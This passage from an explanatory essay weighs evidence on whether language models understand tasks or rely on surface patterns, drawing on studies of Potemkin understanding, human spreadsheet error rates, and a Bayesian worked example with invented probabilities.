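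Even so, these results are some of the best evidence for the broad surface-pattern claim, which predicts such a drop. But the drop wasn't complete. A model that always gave the last number would get North's total right in only a quarter of the 144 layouts. GPT-4o did much better than that on its own questions, so it must have relied on other things besides layout. GPT-4o is also old by now, and the open models in the study are small.

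### Explaining a rule and then breaking it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended with "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

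The researchers named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that a teacher can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and write haikus with the same mistake. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that the person can also write a haiku. If language models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, this inference fails, and a high exam score is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

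They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still gave wrong answers to about 27% of questions about whether something was an example of it. It also failed on about 40% of tasks that required it to produce an example or edit one. (The published rate for recognising examples is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.)

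In another test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so under 2% of the time.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that many students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It criticises the study for having no human comparison group and for doubling the error rates, which makes the results look worse. The post still accepts that people would probably make fewer errors than the models, and treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

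The lack of a human comparison matters most for the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same test. They did check whether one definition was too easy a test, by also requiring some correct answers about examples. This improved the models' later results only modestly. But a model then had to answer ten more questions without a mistake to count as understanding a concept, and someone who is right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time.

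Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, object to the name "Potemkin". A Potemkin village has nothing behind its front, but GPT-4o could state the rhyme rule and recognize that its own poem broke it. They compare a language model to a jury whose members work in relays and leave notes for one another, with nobody in charge. The group that writes the poem may not be the one that knows the rule. Explaining something and doing it are abilities that usually go together in people but may be separate in a model, as with Claude's explanation of 36 + 59. One ability is therefore weaker evidence of the other in a model than in a person.

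This explains how such a failure could happen, but it doesn't make the failure less serious. A model might correctly tell an accountant that a refund should reduce sales and then add the refund to the total. The accountant would still have the wrong total.

### Which mistakes would a parrot make?

The failures fall into four groups. In the table below, "parrot" means a system that relies on surface patterns, and "careless expert" means someone who knows the work but doesn't take enough care over it.

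| Failure | Would a parrot show it? | Would a careless expert show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Details change during long copying | Yes, mainly when the original is unusual | Yes, but seldom on this scale |
| The answer relies on damaged data | Yes, and a warning should help little | Yes, and a warning should help |
| The answer changes with the order of the table | Yes | Rarely |
| The work breaks a rule that the worker can state | Yes | Sometimes, until they read it through |

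Copying errors are hard to classify. Anyone who retypes a long ledger will make mistakes, and will make more if the ledger is longer or other papers cover the desk. It is stranger to lose a tenth or more of a document in one step and return it as finished. The wrong entries would be more informative than the score. Rare names turning into common ones and exact amounts into round ones would suggest that familiar patterns had replaced what was on the page. Repeated or skipped lines would suggest that the model had lost its place, as a clerk might.

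The results on damaged tables mostly fit the idea of a careless expert, because the models could make many of the repairs once they had reason to look for a problem. The results on slipped columns don't fit it as well. An expert who had just received a warning would probably look down the column and find the gap, but the warning helped Claude Opus 4.6 with only three more of the 61 questions.

Sensitivity to order is the most parrot-like of the four. A badly arranged table may slow an accountant down, but it gives them no reason to report a different total.

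GPT-4o's rhyming mistake is less parrot-like than it looks. Poems and songs so often rhyme "out" with "about" or "shout" that a system with nothing but word patterns might have done better. The mistake resembles one in an unrevised first draft, and the model's later answer shows that it could have caught it. o3-mini contradicted itself much less often, which also suggests that some of these failures come from answering without enough intermediate work.

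None of these failures tests the claim that language models don't grasp meaning, because people who understand what they are recording also make mistakes. A bookkeeper who was there when the club bought the sandwiches could still type 84 instead of 48.

A mistake that looks like parroting can have another cause. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small model that other researchers had trained on lists of turns that taxis took in Manhattan. It nearly always chose legal turns, but its performance collapsed when the researchers forced it to make many detours. The researchers concluded that it had come nowhere near learning the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. On unfamiliar routes, the model represented its position on the map too weakly, so noise could shift that position to the wrong crossing.

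Worse mechanisms can also override a correct one, as they did with syllogisms. In experiments on balancing brackets, a constant task in programming, Rai and colleagues found models with both reliable and unreliable mechanisms. The unreliable ones sometimes dominated so much that accuracy was close to zero. When the researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

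## How success and failure should be weighed

In the experiments on brackets, models that almost always failed already contained a reliable mechanism for the task, so failure doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability. Success doesn't prove that it has the ability either, because a model can pass a test by recognising the questions. A critic who lists a hundred blunders and an enthusiast who lists a hundred successes may both be reporting accurately. To judge either list as evidence about the parrot claim, we have to compare how likely those results would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false.

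### Tests that suit the one who takes them

Psychologists have long had this problem with babies and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends using their methods on machines. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows with some objects resting on a surface and others floating in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. They apparently knew that things fall, but the way they handled toys had hidden it.

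A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that live among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had people raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and teach him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

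Firestone suggests three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. The first is to give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture. But when researchers filtered the networks' input through a model of the human retina, the changes that made the networks label a cat as a dog also made people who glimpsed the picture call it a dog. The second is to give people the machine's limits. One network labeled a pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to each participant, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money.

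A tester could show a bookkeeper the whole sales table as one line of text and demand an immediate answer, or let the model take its time and select columns by name. If the model still did much worse than the bookkeeper, the difference would be more significant.

Such adjustments have changed results for language models too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

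Not every failure disappears like this. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did little better than guessing after a million. The pictures were simple and the only possible answers were "same" and "different", so Firestone found no superficial limit that could explain the failure. Those networks are old and weren't language models, but for any system, a failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability once the tester has removed the other likely causes.

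### Mistakes about mistakes, and about successes

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the ability being tested. The test may also demand another skill. For example, answering a question about grammar is a different skill from following grammar. Hu and Frank asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences.

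Addition tests can have a similar problem. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point out that a model receives common numbers such as 100 and 99 as single tokens, so it gets a long number in chunks rather than digit by digit. Models add large numbers much better when testers reduce this difficulty.

The opposite error is anthropomorphism, which here means taking a success as proof of an ability like ours. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. A model that gets North's total right because it is the last number in the table is similarly relying on a cue instead of doing the arithmetic.

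Someone determined to avoid anthropomorphism may go too far and dismiss a success because the method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". Claude, for example, doesn't add 36 and 59 the way schools teach, but whether its method counts as competence at addition should depend on how widely it works.

People also make predictable mistakes without anyone concluding that they can't think, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism*. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle said that the mother, not the father, had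 died.

In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer. If the mistake about Moses doesn't prove that people can't reason, the mistake about the surgeon doesn't prove that models can't. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less prone to the mistake about the surgeon, and how often people and models make such mistakes matters.

### When a slip stops being an excuse

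The distinction between competence and performance can also protect a claim from all evidence. If any failure can be a slip, no failure counts.

Language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a code interpreter.

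They may be right, but a defender can divide almost any task in this way. If a model gets North's total wrong, the defender can say it adds well but is bad at finding rows. If it finds the rows in most tables, the defender can say it is bad only at unusual headings. After enough of these exceptions, the remaining ability is no use to anyone with a real table.

Some linguists think limited time or memory can't excuse language models' errors the way it excuses people's. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", and more so with each extra level of nesting, which limited working memory explains well. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences.

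This objection is reasonable for models that answer at once but weaker for reasoning models. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which the same model did better on hard mathematics and science problems when researchers let it write a longer chain of thought. Still, the objection suggests a good rule, which is that anyone who blames a failure on some limit should be able to remove the limit and see the failure go away. When Dutta and colleagues warned models about damaged tables, most kinds of failure became rarer, but slipped columns remained almost as hard to handle as before.

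Another safeguard is to decide before the test which failures would count. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

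A checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes deciding beforehand whether unusable answers count as failures. Suppose a model gives 80 correct totals, 10 wrong ones and 10 replies that the marking program can't read. Its score is 80% if the unreadable replies count as failures and 89% if they are left out, so a tester who decides afterwards can pick whichever score they prefer.

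For the sales table, an enthusiast might agree in advance to drop the claim that a model has a general procedure if reordering the rows changes more than 5% of its totals, even with a long chain of thought. A critic should also agree to drop the surface-pattern claim if, for example, the model gets 95% of totals right on 1,000 tables in layouts invented for the test. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but writing them down beforehand prevents either side from changing them to suit the result.

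In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) set his criteria in advance. In one of his invented worlds, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so things move only while something pushes them. Models had to work out the rules from everyday descriptions, put them in a form that others could use, and predict what would happen in new situations. A run passed only if it passed every required stage.

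Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the most complicated one, Decay World. Zhang had fixed the criteria in advance, so nobody can turn that zero into a success by relaxing them later. But on such a strict test, a model that made a single mistake in every run can score the same zero as one that understood nothing.

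### How often people get cells wrong

We also need to know how often people fail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of comparing other minds with an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that it threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen with grammar if researchers ignored people's slips but expected networks to be almost perfect.

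Researchers have studied people's mistakes in spreadsheets, a structured task, for decades. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of inspected code. Panko also reports that auditors who closely inspected 85 spreadsheets in real use, often for days, found errors in 94% of them.

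The two figures are consistent because a low error rate per cell still makes at least one error likely across many cells. If errors are independent and the rate is 3.9%, the chance of at least one error among n cells is 1 − (1 − 0.039)ⁿ, or 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives an 18% to 40% chance of an error somewhere in even ten formulas when 2% to 5% of formulas are wrong.

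Experience does little to prevent spreadsheet errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment in which error rates didn't differ significantly among undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. In another experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made a mistake, but 86% of participants had made one.

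Later audits found fewer errors. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, report errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of the formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets, depending on how an error is defined. Many of the errors they studied had no effect on any number. However, the inspectors averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) warns that they may have missed many errors.

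A realistic human error rate is therefore about 1% to 5% of cells. We don't take such errors as evidence that accountants don't understand sales, so a similar rate in a language model isn't evidence that the model is a parrot. A much higher rate might be, but only if both rates are measured in the same unit. If a test marks whole answers that each depend on six cells, someone who gets 3.9% of cells wrong would get about a fifth of the answers wrong.

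### The same score with different mistakes

A bookkeeper and a model can have the same error rate for different reasons. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 tables right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 tables and both to be wrong on one. If they fail on the same ten, the same features of those tables probably cause trouble for both. If the model fails on ten tables that the bookkeeper finds easy, its method is probably different.

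Panko sorts spreadsheet errors into logic errors, such as using the wrong formula, mechanical errors, such as pointing to the wrong cell, and omissions. In one experiment, the shares were 45%, 23% and 31%. In another, omissions made up 53%, apparently because of the wording. The instructions mentioned "crews of two" working "three eight-hour days", and many participants forgot one of these numbers when calculating the cost of labour. The mix of errors depends heavily on the task, so a fair comparison of people and models must give both the same task.

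Even so, people and the strongest models seem to make different kinds of errors. Panko found that people rarely mistyped a number, but when the strongest models in the document-editing tests made errors, they mostly changed the contents of entries rather than dropping them. People often left things out, which was more typical of the weaker models. But the people were building small spreadsheets and the models were editing long documents, which may explain some of the difference.

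Some recent tests record what kind of mistake a model made. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) divides poor attempts into five kinds. In one attempt, the model labelled a sequence correctly except for one borderline case, which looks like a slip. In another, it reasoned correctly about how to divide a shape and placed the lines plausibly, but produced a four-sided piece when the task required five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) separates failures in basic skills, such as reading the material, from failures in the ability under test. With the sales table, misreading 120 as 12 would be the first kind of failure, and adding up the wrong region's rows would be the second.

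The errors in Zhang's Decay World are more informative than the score of zero. The models almost never predicted the wrong direction of change, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to real physics. We would expect this if familiar formulas displaced the new rules, so it supports the surface-pattern claim. The correct directions count against the claim, but only where real physics would have given the opposite direction.

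Zhang also asked the models to review their own work. When it contained an error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. People have the same weakness. Panko asked participants in the experiment with the 86% failure rate to raise their hands if they thought they had made no errors, and well over half did.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a model either uses only surface patterns or has a general procedure that it applies unreliably, and we start by thinking these two explanations equally likely. For each test result, we estimate how probable it would be under each explanation and divide one number by the other. We then multiply the starting odds by these ratios to get the new odds.

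| Result | Probability with surface patterns only | Probability with a general procedure | Ratio in favour of the procedure | Odds so far | Probability of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a public benchmark | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| Follows a new rule | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 10.3 to 1 | 91% |
| Fails after a harmless reshuffle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |

Passing the benchmark hardly matters, because a model would probably pass it whether or not it was a parrot. Success with the new rule is much stronger evidence against the parrot view, since a model relying on surface patterns would rarely succeed. The failure after the reshuffle offsets much of that evidence.

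The result depends on the estimates:

| Change to the example | Odds for the procedure | Probability of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| Surface patterns would follow the new rule with probability 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 46% |
| Surface patterns would fail the reshuffle with probability 0.8, not 0.4 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| The procedure would fail the reshuffle with probability 0.4, not 0.1 | 10.3 to 1 | 91% |
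| The starting odds are 4 to 1 against the procedure | 0.6 to 1 | 39% |

How much a success counts depends heavily on how new the rule is to the model. If similar rules were in the training data, a model using only surface patterns might well follow it, so the success no longer favours the view that the model is applying a procedure. Two people who agree on every test result can also reach different conclusions because they started from different odds.

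Excusing the failure as a slip amounts to raising the procedure's chance of failing the reshuffle from 0.1 to 0.4. The failure is then equally likely under both explanations, so it no longer counts against the procedure. But the chance of passing is now 0.6 under both, so a pass would not have been evidence for the procedure either. With the original numbers, a pass would have favoured it by 0.9 to 0.6. A defender who writes down the estimates before the test can't use 0.1 if the model passes and 0.4 if it fails.

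The 72% also holds only if one of the two explanations is right. Real networks mix procedures and shortcuts, so it makes more sense to ask the question about one kind of task at a time.

### Ten results or one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent under each explanation. That is, whether the model uses surface patterns or has a general procedure, passing one test must not make it more likely to pass the next.

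Repeated tests of one kind are usually not independent. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing a public benchmark if it has the procedure and a 0.7 chance if it uses surface patterns. If ten such benchmarks were independent, passing all ten would favour the procedure by (0.9/0.7)¹⁰, or about 12 to 1, which is more than the new rule contributed. But if all ten resemble the same training material, then in the extreme case a model either passes them all or fails them all. Ten passes would then favour the procedure by only about 1.3 to 1, the same as a single pass.

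Failures that share a cause should also be counted as one piece of evidence. In the 50 working spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited, a single mistake affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). If each wrong cell counted separately as 4 to 1 evidence that the bookkeeper couldn't do the job, ten wrong cells would be evidence of more than a million to one. If one mistake caused all ten, together they are only 4 to 1 evidence.

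People who collect amusing errors by language models often count errors with the same cause as separate pieces of evidence. As Grzankowski and colleagues explain, a model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters. Ten screenshots of miscounted letters probably all show the effects of that one cause.

If changing a model's internal record of an amount changes the total accordingly, this is stronger evidence of competence than another set of correct totals. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, evidence of this kind is almost entirely missing for models that work as agents. The case for or against their competence therefore rests mostly on their behaviour, so it is important to vary the tests.

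### Whether it understands and whether to rely on it

Someone deciding whether to give a model the payroll will look at much the same results as someone asking whether it understands tables, but the answers can differ. In the worked example, there was a 72% chance that the model had a general procedure. The chance that it would fail another harmless reshuffle, assuming the two failures are independent under each explanation, is

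0.28 × 0.4 + 0.72 × 0.1 ≈ 0.18

Proof that the model has the procedure would reduce this only to 10%, still far too high for a payroll that nobody checks. But a firm whose reports always have the same layout might safely use a model that depends on that layout, as long as someone notices when the layout changes.

The same is true of people. The participants in Panko's studies presumably knew what they were adding up, but most large spreadsheets built at their error rates would contain a mistake. In one experiment, people working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, and 86% of their spreadsheets contained an error. For groups of three, the figures were 1.0% and 27%. The groups could do better without anyone understanding accounts better, because members could catch each other's mistakes.

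A person who checks a model's work can make it more reliable in the same way, but not perfectly reliable. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. If a model got 5% of cells wrong and a reviewer caught 60% of those errors, 2% of cells would still be wrong.

A system's best result is a poor guide to its reliability. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research, reports a run that beat the reference solution for one task. On another task, the best of three runs scored 80.4, but the average was 30.75. The best run helps show whether an agent can ever do such work, but a customer who pays for one attempt should look at the average and the worst attempts.

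Testing reliability takes many trials. A model that got 1% of tables wrong would still get 300 in a row right about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, a firm therefore needs to see the model get about 300 tables right in a row, and those tables have to be typical of the ones the firm will use.

The right contents for a test also depend on the question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that a test can leave out part of an ability or measure things unrelated to it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can add should remove misspelt regions and amounts such as "200 est.", because these could lead to a wrong total even if the model can add. A firm that wants to use the model on its own files should include such entries about as often as they occur in those files.
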